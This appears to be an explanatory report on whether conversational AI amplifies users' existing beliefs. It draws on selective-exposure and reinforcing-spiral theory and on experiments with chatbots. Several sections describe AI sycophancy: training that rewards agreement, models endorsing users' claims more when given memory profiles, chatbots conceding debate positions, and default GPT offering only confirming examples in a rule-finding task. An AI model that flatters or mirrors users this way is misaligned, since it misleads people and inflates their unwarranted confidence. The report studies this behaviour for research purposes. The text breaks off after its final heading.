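# Do conversational AI systems amplify users' preexisting dispositions and beliefs?

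## What amplification means and what media research predicts

Conversational AI systems, or chatbots, are programs such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini that answer people in ordinary language. Many people now bring them political questions, family quarrels, career decisions and private worries. Researchers want to know whether these conversations push people further in the direction they already lean. Communication researchers have studied much the same question about newspapers, television and social media for decades, and many of the predictions that can be tested on chatbots come from their theories.

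A woman who is leaning towards quitting her job might talk it over with a chatbot one evening and end up more certain that she should leave. The chatbot may have amplified her leaning. But if it recommends quitting to everyone who asks, including people who would rather stay, this was ordinary persuasion. Or perhaps only people who have nearly made up their minds ask a chatbot. Chatbot users would then seem more decided than other people even if the chatbot had influenced nobody, which is a selection effect. She might also have become more certain that evening without the chatbot, for example because she had another bad day at work.

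### A definition

Amplification means that a chatbot moves a person further in the direction they already leaned than they would have gone without it. To put this as a formula, score her position from −50 (certain to stay) to +50 (certain to quit). Let s be +1 for a person who leaned towards quitting before the conversation and −1 for a person who leaned towards staying. Let Y1 be the person's later position with the chatbot, and Y0 the later position the same person would have reached without it. Amplification is a positive average of

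s(Y1 − Y0).

Suppose the woman starts at +20, ends the evening at +32, and would have reached +26 without the chatbot. She moved 12 points, but the chatbot accounts for only 6 of them. A colleague who leaned towards staying starts at −20, ends at −29 with the chatbot, and would have ended at −24 without it. His score is (−1) × (−29 + 24) = 5. The factor s makes both scores positive even though the two people moved in opposite directions.

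Y can also stand for things other than an opinion, such as loneliness, suspicion or how certain a person is. It should not stand for attitude extremity, the distance of an opinion from the middle of the scale. If a chatbot argues a person from +5 to −30, the person's opinion becomes more extreme, but the original leaning has been reversed, and the formula correctly gives a large negative number.

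Persuasion needs more care, because the simple average can hide it. Imagine a chatbot that shifts everybody 5 points towards quitting. People who already leaned that way score +5 and the others −5, so a sample with equal numbers on each side averages zero. If 80% of the sample leaned towards quitting, however, the average is +3, and plain persuasion passes for amplification. The remedy is to work out the effect on each side separately. Write E₊ for the average of Y1 − Y0 among people who leaned towards quitting, and E₋ for the same average among people who leaned towards staying. Then

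persuasion = (E₊ + E₋)/2, and amplification = (E₊ − E₋)/2.

If E₊ is 7 and E₋ is −1, the chatbot moved both sides 3 points towards quitting and also moved each side 4 points in the direction it already leaned. The two sides finish 8 points further apart than they would have without the chatbot, which is divergence. A negative amplification value means convergence.

Nobody can observe both Y1 and Y0 for the same person at the same time. Experimenters instead assign people at random to use a chatbot or not, which removes selection, and compare the two groups' averages. They still have to decide what the group without the chatbot does, such as sitting quietly, searching the web or talking to a friend. The choice matters because a chatbot could well amplify opinions compared with sitting quietly but moderate them compared with spending an hour on partisan websites.

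### Why a before-and-after comparison misleads

Many claims about chatbots rest on surveying people before and after they chat, but survey scores can change even when opinions don't. Suppose 100 people all hold the same settled opinion, +20, but on any given day a random half of them answer +30 and the other half answer +10. The 50 who answer +30 on the first survey look like firm believers. A week later, half of these 50 answer +30 and half answer +10, so their average has dropped 10 points to +20, although nothing has happened to them. The 50 who first answered +10 rise to an average of +20 in the same way. Statisticians call this regression to the mean.

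Now suppose a chatbot really does add 4 points to everyone's opinion.

| First answer | Later average without chatbot | Later average with chatbot | Before-and-after change | True effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +30 | +20 | +24 | −6 | +4 |
| +10 | +20 | +24 | +14 | +4 |

A researcher who recruited only the firm-looking people and had no control group would conclude that the chatbot calms strong opinions. If they recruited only the lukewarm-looking people, they would conclude that it radicalises moderates, and would overstate the effect more than threefold. Subtracting the control group's change gives 4 in both rows, because regression to the mean affects people with and without the chatbot equally. The problem is worst when people enter a study at an unusual moment. Someone who downloads a companion app in their loneliest week of the year will probably feel less lonely a month later, whatever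 the app does.

### Selective exposure

Selective exposure is people's tendency to choose information that fits what they already believe. It became a major topic in social psychology through Leon Festinger's 1957 theory of cognitive dissonance. Festinger held that conflicting thoughts cause discomfort, and that people committed to a view look for support and neglect challenges to escape this discomfort. In the typical experiment, participants state an opinion or make a decision and then choose what to read from a list of titles, half for their position and half against. In an early version from 1961, mothers said whether heredity or environment mattered more in a child's development and then chose between speeches for the two positions. Most chose the speech they already agreed with.

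A 1965 review of later experiments found that when people chose freely in the laboratory, the results contradicted Festinger about as often as they supported him. *Feeling Validated Versus Being Correct* (Hart, Albarracín and colleagues, 2009) pooled 91 studies with just under 8,000 participants and found a moderate preference for agreeable information (d = 0.36, 95% confidence interval 0.34 to 0.39). The unit of d is the standard deviation, the usual spread of answers in a group. For a single choice between two articles, a d of 0.36 converts, by the paper's method, to odds of nearly two to one in favour of the agreeable article. Albarracín similarly told the Illinois News Bureau that people are willing to seek out the other side about one time in three. Frimer (2017) gives the meta-analysis's figure for political issues alone as 0.46, or odds of about 2.3 to one.

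Results varied widely around the average. One group in the pool preferred opposing information by 1.5 standard deviations, and a group of smokers preferred agreeable information by 3.3. Hart and colleagues found the bias stronger among closed-minded people and on issues that touched participants' values, and weaker among people who felt confident of their position or had just received support for it. It reversed when opposing information helped with a current goal, as it would for someone preparing for a debate.

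All of this concerns what people choose to read. Agreeable reading produces amplification only if it then changes the reader.

### Reinforcing spirals

The communication researcher Michael Slater combined media choice and media effects in a single loop, the reinforcing spirals model, which he set out in 2007 and developed in 2015. *How to Capture Reciprocal Communication Dynamics* (Thomas, Shehata and colleagues, 2021) describes how media use shifts a person's attitude, which then influences their later media use. Slater's earlier work with adolescents is a standard example. Violent media appeared to make them more aggressive, which in turn appeared to lead them to more violent media.

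This kind of loop does not drive most people to extremes, and Slater never expected it to. Long (2023) points out in *Stability as an Outcome in Communication Research* that the many studies reporting positive effects in both directions, read literally, imply that everyone should become extreme. Slater treated the runaway phase, in which media use and attitude both keep growing, as temporary. Thomas and colleagues explain that particular events or prominent issues trigger it, such as a threat to a group the person identifies with. More often the mutual influence continues but holds an attitude at a high level. Slater called this state maintenance and wrote that it "will rarely lead to extremes of attitude or behavior". One reason is that a person near the end of a scale has little room left to move. In many people the influence is weak to begin with. They use just enough agreeable media to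 stay comfortable, and small departures from their usual position correct themselves. Slater called this homeostasis. He expected stronger spirals in people who live in a relatively closed social circle, where fewer outside influences counteract them.

If the first round of use moves an attitude by 4 points and each later round adds half as much as the one before, the total shift is 4 + 2 + 1 + ½ and so on, which never exceeds 8 points. The shift grows without limit only if the additions do not shrink fast enough, for instance if each round adds as much as the last. Because a real feedback loop can level off, a study that finds one over two or three rounds has not yet shown that the shift will grow without limit.

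Long points out that researchers have used "reinforcement" to mean both making an attitude stronger and keeping it where it is. In the 1940s Paul Lazarsfeld and colleagues concluded that election campaigns mostly reinforced attitudes in the second sense, by keeping party supporters from defecting. The formula for amplification counts this effect. If a voter starts at +20 and stays there with the media, but would have slipped to +12 without them, the amplification is +8, even though a before-and-after comparison shows no change.

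Slater's loop is a claim about what happens within one person, so testing it means following the same people over time and comparing each person with their own usual behavior. Thomas and colleagues cite a study of adolescents who used several media at once. Those who did this more than their peers also had more attention problems. But when an individual adolescent did it more than usual, their attention problems did not subsequently rise, and a rise in attention problems was not followed by more use of several media at once. A survey which finds that heavy chatbot users are lonelier than light users compares different people, so it does not test the loop.

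### Who is affected

Average media effects are small. For example, the meta-analyses that Valkenburg and Peter (2013) took as a starting point in *The Differential Susceptibility to Media Effects Model* found correlations between 0.08 and 0.19 for violent video games and aggression. A small average may mean that everyone changes a little or that a few people change a lot. If one person in ten shifts by a full standard deviation and the other nine do not change, the average shift is 0.1 standard deviations. Valkenburg and Peter built the four propositions of their model around the second possibility.

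"The Differential Susceptibility to Media Effects Model" proposes that media effects depend on three kinds of susceptibility. Dispositional susceptibility covers personality, attitudes, beliefs and moods. Developmental susceptibility comes with age and maturity, and social susceptibility comes from family, friends, school and the wider culture. The paper also proposes that media produce their effects through a person's state during use, which can be cognitive (attention and the effort to understand), emotional, or excitative (bodily arousal). It predicts the strongest and most lasting effects when cognitive engagement is high, alone or together with one of the other two states.

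The third proposition bears most directly on amplification. It holds that the traits that lead people to choose certain content also change how strongly they respond to it. An aggressive teenager, for example, is more likely both to choose a violent film and to react to it. Valkenburg and Peter explain this by congruency, arguing that content that partly matches what a person already thinks is easier to process and so feels pleasantly familiar. They call the evidence that dispositions predict media use strong, but acknowledge that the evidence for stronger responses is weaker. The fourth proposition extends Slater's feedback loop, with effects influencing later media use, later responses and the traits themselves.

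The model also includes factors that limit amplification. People who find content too arousing or too far from their beliefs may look away or reinterpret it. Friends and family who contradict a message weaken its effect, since people tend to trust those they know over the media, while agreement from the people around them strengthens it.

The developmental psychologist Jay Belsky gave almost the same name, differential susceptibility, to a narrower claim, that some children respond more than others to both good and bad surroundings. Michael Pluess and Belsky found this pattern in 761 young children. Those who had been difficult infants showed the most behaviour problems after poor child care and the fewest after good care, while care quality made less difference to easy-going infants. Assary, Krebs and Eley (2023), in *Practitioner Review*, contrast this sensitivity with mere vulnerability.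 In the vulnerability view, called diathesis-stress, some people are more easily harmed but gain nothing extra from good conditions. Most of the interactions that researchers find between children's traits and their upbringing fit diathesis-stress, according to Loginova and Slobodskaya (2021) in *Interactions Between Child Personality and Parenting in Relation to Child Well-Being*.

Valkenburg and Peter's model is compatible with either pattern, since it requires only that effects differ between people. If lonely users are only more vulnerable to harm, a better-designed companion chatbot would at most spare them that harm. If they are more susceptible in Belsky's sense, to both good and bad influences, it would also benefit them more than it benefits other users. Researchers can distinguish the two patterns statistically if a study includes both good and bad conditions.

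### What a chatbot adds

A newspaper prints the same text for all its readers. *Theoretical Foundations of Social Media Uses and Effects* (2022), a handbook chapter on adolescents, notes that social media's filters and algorithms cater to users' preferences more than mass media do. But a conventional feed mostly picks from material that other people have made for an audience, while a chatbot composes its text for one person, in reply to that person's words.

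A chatbot user has no list of titles to choose from and instead selects information by wording a question. "Why is my sister so selfish?" invites a different answer from "Was I unfair to my sister?" Hart and colleagues excluded studies in which people chose questions instead of articles, reasoning that a question that assumes a belief can still get an answer that contradicts it. Their two-to-one odds therefore do not apply to chatbots. How much a slanted question slants the answer depends on the chatbot.

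A chatbot also adapts its replies to what the user has said so far in the conversation. If the user objects, it can answer the objection or give way. A round of influence that once took a week of television can take a minute with a chatbot. Some chatbots also personalise answers across conversations, using stored facts about the user or a memory of earlier chats.

Training can also produce sycophancy, a tendency to agree with, validate or flatter the user beyond what the facts warrant. After a language model has learned to predict text, developers commonly train it further on human judgements. People compare two answers to the same question and pick the better one. Developers train a second program, called a reward model, to predict these choices, and then adjust the chatbot to produce answers with high predicted scores. If people pick answers that agree with them slightly more often than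 equally good answers that do not, the reward model learns to score agreement more highly and the chatbot learns to agree more, even if nobody involved wants flattery.

An idealised calculation shows how training can amplify a slight preference for agreement. Suppose two answers differ only in that one agrees with the user, and people pick that one 55% of the time. In the standard model of such choices, the answers' scores differ by the logarithm of the odds, ln(0.55/0.45), or about 0.2. Training then multiplies the odds of the agreeing answer by e^(0.2/β), where β sets how firmly developers hold the chatbot to its earlier behaviour. If β is 0.1, a chatbot that used to give the two answers equally often now gives the agreeing one about 88% of the time. Real training seldom reaches this theoretical end point, and people also reward accuracy when they can recognise it, which counteracts the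 preference for agreement. Developers can also correct for sycophancy, so how much remains in a given chatbot has to be measured.

### Predictions for chatbots

If selective exposure drives amplification, people will word their questions to suit their views, and a chatbot will amplify those views more when users write their own questions than when a researcher supplies neutral ones. This explanation would be less plausible if users asked for the opposing case as readily as for their own, or if the effect were the same whoever wrote the questions.

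Slater's model predicts that a person's attitudes and chatbot use reinforce each other. After a conversation that strengthens a leaning, the user should return more often or ask more one-sided questions, and the leaning should strengthen again before it levels off. A study over several weeks could contradict this by finding that changes in a person's attitude never alter later use, or that changes in use never alter the attitude. No change in the average attitude would be harder to interpret, because the model allows for growth, a plateau or a return to normal. The model is therefore difficult to refute unless researchers say beforehand whose leanings they expect to strengthen in this way and when.

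Valkenburg and Peter's model suggests that the average effect will be modest but conceal large differences between users, and that the same traits will predict both who seeks out a certain kind of conversation and who changes most because of it. Similar effects across all kinds of users would count against the model, as would a finding that chatbots influence people more with uncongenial arguments than with congenial ones. If researchers test many traits, at least one is likely to appear to matter by chance, so a result for a trait they named in advance is stronger evidence than one they found afterwards. Belsky's theory predicts more specifically that the users whom a bad chatbot harms most should also gain most from a good one. If they suffer more from the bad one but gain no more than others from the good one, the vulnerability view fits better.

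Training on approval suggests a prediction that does not follow from any of the older theories. If people use a sycophantic chatbot without instructing it to agree, disagree or persuade, it should push those on opposite sides of a question apart, and a more sycophantic model should push them further apart. If their views converged instead, that would show that something else in the chatbot's answers, perhaps the facts they contain, outweighs its agreement with users.

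## Chatbots compared with web search, and answers shaped by the user

People word their questions to suit their views, and they do so more with a chatbot than with a search engine. Sharma, Liao and Xiao (2024) found this in two online experiments on political topics, reported in *Generative Echo Chamber?*. They built the search page and the chatbots themselves, and used a 2023 version of GPT-4 to write the chatbots' answers. These systems are now several generations old, but the design is still useful because it separates what people ask from what they come to believe.

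### The two experiments

In the first experiment, 115 Americans were each given one of three topics: universal health care, federal money for sanctuary cities (which limit their cooperation with immigration authorities), or relief from student debt. They rated their attitude on a six-point scale without a midpoint, so everyone had to take a side. They then made at least three queries to gather information for a short essay. They were randomly assigned to use a web search page, a chatbot, or a chatbot that linked to its sources. All three systems drew on the same 47 documents per topic (18 in favour, 20 against and 9 neutral), and the chatbots were instructed to stay neutral.

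Sharma and colleagues measured one-sided searching by taking the percentage of a person's queries that favoured their own side and subtracting the percentage that favoured the other. Someone with three favourable queries and two unfavourable ones scores 20. Web searchers averaged 1.5, chatbot users 15.0, and users of the chatbot with links 16.2. The two chatbots differed from web search by 0.76 and 0.60 standard deviations, which is a medium to large effect. The effect is more modest in everyday terms, because people made only three or four queries each, so a score of 15 means roughly one extra query on their own side for every two people. The links to sources made no difference, and few people opened them.

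In the second experiment, another 148 people used a chatbot slanted either towards or against their own view. The 75 people who had used a neutral chatbot in the first experiment served as the comparison group. To slant a chatbot, the researchers removed the documents that argued for the other side and told the model which side to favour.

| Average score | Web search | Neutral chatbot | Agreeing chatbot | Opposing chatbot |
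|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-sided queries (percentage points) | 1.5 | 15.6 | 42.9 | 12.3 |
| Attitude change towards own side (six-point scale) | 0.03 | 0.00 | 0.27 | 0.08 |
| Essay sentences for own side minus other side (percentage points) | 35.4 | 34.8 | 51.7 | 15.6 |
| Agreement with a congenial article minus an opposing one (five-point scale) | 0.80 | 1.84 | 2.44 | 1.51 |

By the definition of amplification, the neutral chatbot did no more than web search. Attitudes did not change in either group, and the essays were equally one-sided. The groups differed only in how they rated two unfamiliar articles after searching (last row). Chatbot users favoured the article that agreed with their views by about twice as much as web searchers did. Sharma and colleagues count this as polarisation, but it is weaker evidence than a changed attitude would be, because nobody rated articles before the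 search. Chatbot users may simply have become more familiar with the arguments on their own side.

The agreeing chatbot affected people's queries more clearly than their attitudes. Their queries were about one standard deviation more one-sided than with the neutral chatbot, and 1.19 standard deviations more than with the opposing one. Their attitudes shifted by 0.27 points, which was 0.39 standard deviations more than in the neutral group, but this difference narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.053). The researchers had also recruited the neutral group earlier, so they did not randomly assign people between it and the slanted chatbots. They did randomly assign people to the agreeing or opposing chatbot, and attitude change did not differ significantly between those two groups.

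Users recognised bias more easily when it opposed their views than when it supported them. They rated the opposing chatbot as slanted, but their ratings of the agreeing chatbot did not differ reliably from those of the neutral one.

### From the question to the answer

A search box encourages people to type keywords such as "sanctuary city funding", which take no side, while a chatbot encourages full sentences, which can easily express a view on a disputed subject. One participant began a question about student debt by calling American college "disgusting overpriced and greedy". The chatbot searched for the passages closest in meaning to the question and passed them to GPT-4 together with the earlier conversation. A question about the benefits of a policy will tend to retrieve passages about its benefits. The user's next question then builds on that answer. One person wrote "Tell me about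 the arguments in favor of sanctuary cities", apparently accepting an offer from the chatbot.

The experiments establish fairly well that people ask a chatbot more opinionated questions than they type into a web search, at least for this task. It is less clear whether slanted questions produced slanted answers. If the neutral chatbot's answers had left out the opposing side, its users' essays should have been more one-sided than the web searchers' essays, but they were not.

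Sharma and colleagues did not analyse the conversations turn by turn, but their second experiment gives indirect evidence about follow-up questions. The chatbot's opinion could only affect questions after the first, because people typed that one before seeing any answer. With fewer than four questions per session, the later ones must have been nearly 40 points more one-sided with the agreeing chatbot than with the neutral one to raise the overall score by 27. People were probably not just asking about whatever had come up, because the opposing chatbot should then have pulled their questions strongly towards the other side, and it hardly moved them. They seem to have followed up on answers they agreed with but not on those they disagreed with. This resembles one of Slater's spirals over a few minutes, although only the questions clearly changed.

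Counting queries also makes web search look more balanced than it was. Web searchers could be selective again when choosing which results to open, and they opened an average of 4.5 congenial articles and 3.3 opposing ones. Chatbot users had no list of results to choose from, but they spent 117 seconds reading congenial answers and 79 seconds reading opposing ones. Clicks and seconds are not strictly comparable, but both groups favoured their own side by a ratio of roughly 1.4 or 1.5 to one. Part of the chatbot's effect may have been to move the selection from the list of results to the wording of the question.

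### How users move the chatbot

In these experiments the researchers set the chatbot's opinion. A chatbot in ordinary use can also shift towards the person it is talking to.

In an early test, *Large Language Models are Echo Chambers*, Nehring, Gabryszak and colleagues (2024) rewrote tweets on climate change, abortion, feminism and atheism as 333 opinionated statements and gave them to five systems: Blenderbot, Godel, Davinci, a Llama model and ChatGPT running on GPT-3.5. On average the systems agreed about three times as often as they disagreed. The ratio was 6.2 for Llama and 1.6 for ChatGPT, which often replied that it had no opinion. Nehring and colleagues' explanation is that language models learn to predict how a text continues, and that in most texts a sentence agrees with the one before it.

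The ratios do not show how much users influenced the models' answers. A system with fixed views would also agree with many statements, and these five systems, all now obsolete, agreed more readily with statements in favour of a cause than with statements against it. About 60% of the statements were in favour, which would raise the ratios even if users had no effect on the answers. A better test would give the same model a statement and its opposite and count how often it agrees with both.

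*Beyond One-Way Influence* (Jiang, Guo and colleagues, 2025), a later experiment, measured both sides of the conversation. It recruited 266 Americans and assigned each person one of 50 controversial topics, such as whether high schools should require community service. One group read a fixed statement against their own view and could search the web. The others spent at least ten minutes debating with GPT-4o, which was instructed to argue against them. In half of these debates, GPT-4o also received a profile with the person's age, education, occupation, personality, general opinions and written argument on the topic.

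The chatbot's position changed more than people's did. On a five-point scale, the standard chatbot's position changed by an average of 1.19 points and the personalised chatbot's by 1.48. People's positions changed by 0.87 and 0.93 points in the two chat groups, neither of which differed significantly from the 0.75-point change among those who only read the statement. In 89 of the 166 debates, the gap closed mainly because the chatbot's position changed, and in 36 mainly because the person's did. The chatbot usually moved towards the middle without adopting the user's view. About 40% of emotional appeals were followed by a change in its stance.

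Jiang and colleagues conclude that personalisation amplified the shifts on both sides. Their results suggest this but don't establish it, because they compared each chatbot with the reading group rather than with each other. A rough calculation from the published averages puts the difference between the two chatbots at 0.29 points, with a 95% interval from about −0.05 to 0.63. Personalisation may also have made the chatbot more persuasive. Six people in the personalised group changed their views so much that they swapped sides with the chatbot, compared with one in the standard group.

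The human results are hard to use as evidence about amplification because the researchers recorded the size of each person's change and ignored its direction. Someone who hardened by one point counts the same as someone who softened by one point. The experiment does show that GPT-4o often failed to keep up an opposing argument for ten minutes, even when instructed to.

Other language models can also change a chatbot's stated beliefs. *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models* (Geng, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes a test in which GPT-5 first chose between two opposing answers to a moral dilemma or to a question about whether to meet a risky request. It then debated the matter with another language model for ten rounds and answered again. GPT-5 switched to the opposite answer in 54.7% of cases.

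The percentage therefore counts reversed answers, not how much confidence GPT-5 lost. On a separate scale from 0 to 100, GPT-5's answers moved an average of 29 points from their starting position. No human user took part in the test, which used questions on which models from different companies often disagree. Reversals are probably easiest to produce on such questions. Under the same conditions, Claude 4 Sonnet reversed 24.9% of its answers and DeepSeek V3.1 reversed 44.4%.

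How often a model changes its answers depends heavily on what the conversation contains. GPT-5 reversed 72.7% of its answers when another model tried to persuade it with facts. On a different set of political questions, it reversed 13.5% after reading long texts and only 1.7% after doing its own web research. Geng and colleagues found that stated beliefs changed early in the persuasive conversations, which suggests that a user who argues hard may need fewer than ten rounds to change a model's answer. These percentages include both sycophantic reversals and reversals prompted by good arguments, which are not sycophancy.

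### Memory and user profiles

A chatbot with memory can adjust to a user before the conversation starts, because developers can insert what it has stored about that user ahead of each new question. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) measured how this affects unwarranted agreement, where a model endorses or fails to challenge a claim that needs correction or qualification. They wrote 3,298 messages tailored to 953 invented people and tested 14 models with and without a one-paragraph profile of the matching person.

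The profile raised unwarranted agreement in all 14 models, by 7.0 percentage points on average. The increase ranged from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. Someone else's profile made little difference, and a long conversation about mathematics, science and coding lowered agreement slightly, so extra text alone does not explain the result. When such a conversation came between the profile and the question, agreement was only 2.4 points higher than with no added material. Long conversations with personal content raised agreement by about 2 points, even when they belonged to a different invented person, so a personal tone may account for some of the effect.

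Bhattacharjee and colleagues also varied how open the invented user sounded to disagreement. When models had no user profile, they gave unwarranted agreement to 34% of messages from users who sounded closed to disagreement and 14% of messages from users who sounded open to it. This directly links a disposition to the answers a person receives. Hart and colleagues had found that closed-minded people choose reading that agrees with them more often than others do. With a chatbot, they may also get more agreement without looking for it.

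Jain, Park and colleagues (2025) found a similar but less uniform effect using real conversations. In their study, *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, 38 American students used a chatbot for two weeks, averaging 90 queries each. The researchers then gave five models ten personal conflicts from a Reddit forum whose members had judged the writer to be in the wrong. They counted an answer as sycophantic if it did not say or imply that the user had done something wrong. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave such answers 30% of the time without context, and a memory profile drawn from a student's chats raised the rate by an estimated 45 percentage points. The increase was 33 points for Claude Sonnet 4 and 16 for GPT-4.1 Mini. GPT-5.1's rate did not change significantly.

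Much of this may come from the instruction to personalise. The profiles came with that instruction and the full chats did not. The full chats contained more information about the same students, but they raised the rate by only 12 points for Gemini, 4 for GPT-4.1 Mini and 2 for Claude. Llama 4 Scout showed the opposite pattern, with a 25-point increase from the full chats and no significant change from the profiles. A developer who wants to limit agreement would have to test how a particular model uses its memory, because the amount of stored information does not reliably predict how much the model will agree.

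Jain and colleagues also asked the students to rate how closely short explanations of possible government policies matched their own political views. The model wrote some explanations with access to the student's chats and some without. Access made no difference on average, but it raised the match by a quarter to half a point on a four-point scale when the model had correctly guessed the student's politics. Many chats about coursework and cooking reveal little about a person's politics, so a model has little to mirror. Explicit profiles make the guessing easier. *Personalization Increases Affective Alignment but Has Role-Dependent Effects on Epistemic Independence* (2026) reports that models became more open to a user's opinions in debates once they had personal information. In one closely studied model, basic demographic facts were enough to produce this effect.

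A chatbot's memory can also fail in ways that have little to do with opinions. The benchmark *OP-Bench* (2026) includes cases that test whether a chatbot will confirm something the user refers to even though its memory doesn't contain it. A user who already misremembers events in their own favour could mistake that confirmation for an independent record.

All of these tests measure the chatbot's answers. None of them followed users to see whether the added agreement moved their opinions.

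### Choosing a question instead of a source

Festinger probably would not have called all of this selective exposure. Participants in the classic experiments turned down opposing articles, whereas a chatbot user who asks about the benefits of debt relief has not turned down an article on its costs and may plan to ask about them next. Sharma and colleagues' first experiment suggests that a desire for agreement is not the main reason chatbot users ask one-sided questions. People were randomly assigned to the systems, so web searchers presumably wanted agreement as much as chatbot users did, yet their queries were almost perfectly balanced. Writing in sentences rather than keywords seems to have led people to express opinions they would otherwise have left out.

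The second experiment comes closer to the old idea, because people pursued agreeable answers and showed little interest in exploring opposing ones. The comparison is still loose, because a headline lets readers roughly predict what they will get, which a question does not.

When a chatbot agrees with users because of a stored profile, the users have not selected the information themselves. Two people could type the same neutral question and receive different answers because the chatbot remembers different things about them. Asking balanced questions might help against one-sided wording, but it would not prevent this kind of agreement. The user would have to turn the memory off, or the developer would have to stop the chatbot from using it for questions where it should not affect the answer.

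Choosing a chatbot for its political reputation, much as people choose newspapers, would be selective exposure in the traditional sense. We can't tell from the experiments described here how common this is, because the researchers decided which system each person used. Some people may well choose this way, since participants in other experiments have tended to prefer chatbots that agree with them. If they do, experiments with random assignment understate amplification in daily life, because they give many people chatbots they wouldn't have picked. Researchers could test this by letting half of the participants choose among chatbots with known political leanings, assigning chatbots to the other half at random, and comparing how much each group's views change.

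## The number-rule experiment and how agreeable evidence raises confidence

Political opinions usually have no agreed answer to check them against. Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, instead used a puzzle with one right answer, which let them measure separately whether people grew more certain and whether they came closer to the truth.

### Wason's task with a chatbot

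In the original experiment, published in 1960, the psychologist Peter Wason told people that the numbers 2-4-6 followed a hidden rule and asked them to discover it by proposing other sets of three. After each proposal, an experimenter told them whether it followed the rule. Someone who suspects "even numbers going up by two" will typically try 8-10-12. Wason's rule was "increasing numbers", so every set like this follows it and the person gets no sign that the guess is wrong. Jhaveri, GX-Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Failing to Falsify*, report that only 6 of the 29 participants announced the right rule at their first attempt, although 21 found it eventually. Those six had tried an average of 1.79 sets that broke their own guess for every set that fitted it, compared with 0.24 among the others.

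Trying examples that fit a guess can expose an error when the true rule is narrower than the guess, because some of the examples will fail. The strategy goes wrong in Wason's puzzle because the true rule is broader than most people's guesses.

In Batista and Griffiths' version, the true rule was that all three numbers must be even. The 557 participants, recruited online, went through three rounds. In each round they saw a sequence, guessed the rule and rated from 0 to 100 how likely their guess was to be correct. Everyone saw 2-4-6 first, and a chatbot running on GPT-5.1 then provided the other two sequences. Five groups used versions of the chatbot with different instructions.

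| Version | How the chatbot chose sequences | Found the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Random | From a fixed list of random even numbers, whatever the guess | 29.5% |
| Disconfirming | To contradict the guess while following the true rule | 14.1% |
| Agreeable | No instruction about sequences, but told to praise the person's thinking | 11.8% |
| Confirming | To fit both the guess and the true rule | 8.4% |
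| Default GPT | No instruction beyond running the game | 5.9% |

Between the first and third rounds, confidence rose by 9.5 points with the confirming version and by 5.4 points with default GPT (d = 0.24, 95% interval 0.04 to 0.43). It fell by 20.6 points with the disconfirming version and by 56.8 points with random sequences. Most people in the random group had good reason to lose confidence, since about 70% still had the wrong rule at the end.

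The difference in discovery rates between default GPT and random sequences is large and well supported (23.6 percentage points, 95% interval 13.2 to 34.0). More people dropped out of the random group, where 16% gave no final confidence rating, but counting that 16% as failures would lower the group's discovery rate only to about 25%. The other differences are less certain. The difference between the confirming and disconfirming versions could be chance (p = 0.14), and the difference between default GPT and the disconfirming version was barely significant in a one-sided test (p = 0.043).

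Batista and Griffiths also conclude that default GPT raised confidence about as much as a chatbot instructed to confirm guesses. But their test treated two versions as equivalent if they differed by less than 11.3 points, which is twice default GPT's own effect, so versions with quite different effects could count as equivalent.

The 5.4-point rise is a before-and-after change, and no group rated its guess three times without seeing new sequences, so some of the rise might have happened anyway. People could also change their guess between rounds, so the two ratings may refer to different rules. The comparisons between groups are more reliable. Default GPT left people 26 points more confident than the disconfirming version did and 62 points more confident than random sequences did, mostly because those alternatives lowered confidence. Compared with random evidence, default GPT therefore amplified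 people's first guesses mainly by leaving them unchallenged. The experiment tested guesses that people had formed minutes earlier rather than lasting dispositions.

Praise was probably not the main cause, because people who used the agreeable version found the rule at least as often as those who used default GPT. Language models may favour examples that fit a guess. Jhaveri and colleagues had eleven models play a similar game, in which each model tested its own guesses. GPT-4o tried about four sequences that fit its guess for every one that broke it, and it found the rule in 11% of games. Instructions to look for counterexamples raised success from 42% to 56% among models that write out their reasoning before answering. A chatbot with the same tendency would offer a user 8-10-12 even if its developers had removed all flattery. Batista and Griffiths suggest another possibility, that the model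 treats a stated guess as a request for examples of it.

### Why fitting examples raise confidence

Batista and Griffiths' explanation does not require users who want to be right or who reason badly. Their user follows Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief in light of evidence. For two competing rules it can be written as

new odds = old odds × p(example | narrow rule) / p(example | broad rule).

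The fraction compares how likely the example would be under each rule.

Suppose, for illustration, that the narrow rule, "even numbers going up by two", fits 50 sequences, and the broad true rule, "all even", fits 1,000, including those 50. The user assumes that examples are drawn at random from the sequences that fit the true rule, which *Teaching Recombinable Motifs Through Simple Examples* calls strong sampling. Any sequence that fits both rules then has a probability of 1/50 under the narrow rule and 1/1,000 under the broad one, so each such example multiplies the odds for the narrow rule by 20. A user who starts at odds of 1 to 9, or 10% confidence, moves to 20 to 9 after one example and to about 44 to 1, or 98% confidence, after two. The chatbot has said nothing false, since both examples follow the true rule.

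The user's reasoning would be sound if the examples were random, because two random sequences from the broad rule would both fit the narrow one only once in 400 times. But the chatbot picked sequences that fit the narrow rule because the user had mentioned it, and would have done so whichever rule was true. The correct multiplier is therefore 1, and the odds should have stayed at 1 to 9.

By contrast, when sequences are drawn at random from those that fit the true rule, the first one has a 95% chance of breaking the narrow rule and eliminating it. This would explain why confidence fell so sharply in the random group.

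Batista and Griffiths also prove that agreeable examples leave the average belief unchanged. Write p(h) for a user's belief in rule h, and suppose that users state each rule as their guess with that probability. If the chatbot draws its example d from the stated rule, the overall probability of seeing d is P(d), the sum of p(d | h)p(h) over all the rules. This is also the denominator in Bayes' rule, so the two cancel when one averages the new belief over all possible examples:

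Σ P(d) × [p(d | h)p(h) / P(d)] = p(h).

Suppose, using the example numbers, that 1,000 users each give the narrow rule a 10% chance. About 100 will state it, receive a fitting example and rise to 69% confidence in it. The other 900 will state the broad rule and receive a random even sequence. By chance, 45 of these sequences will also fit the narrow rule, and those users will rise to 69% as well. The remaining 855 will drop to zero. Average confidence across all 1,000 users is still 10% (145 × 69% ÷ 1,000).

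Over a long conversation, each user becomes nearly certain of one rule, but the share who settle on the right one is no larger than the share who would have guessed it at the start. Users who guessed right have no better grounds for their added certainty than users who guessed wrong. A survey of average belief would find no change, even though every user's belief moved.

### A model of delusional spiralling

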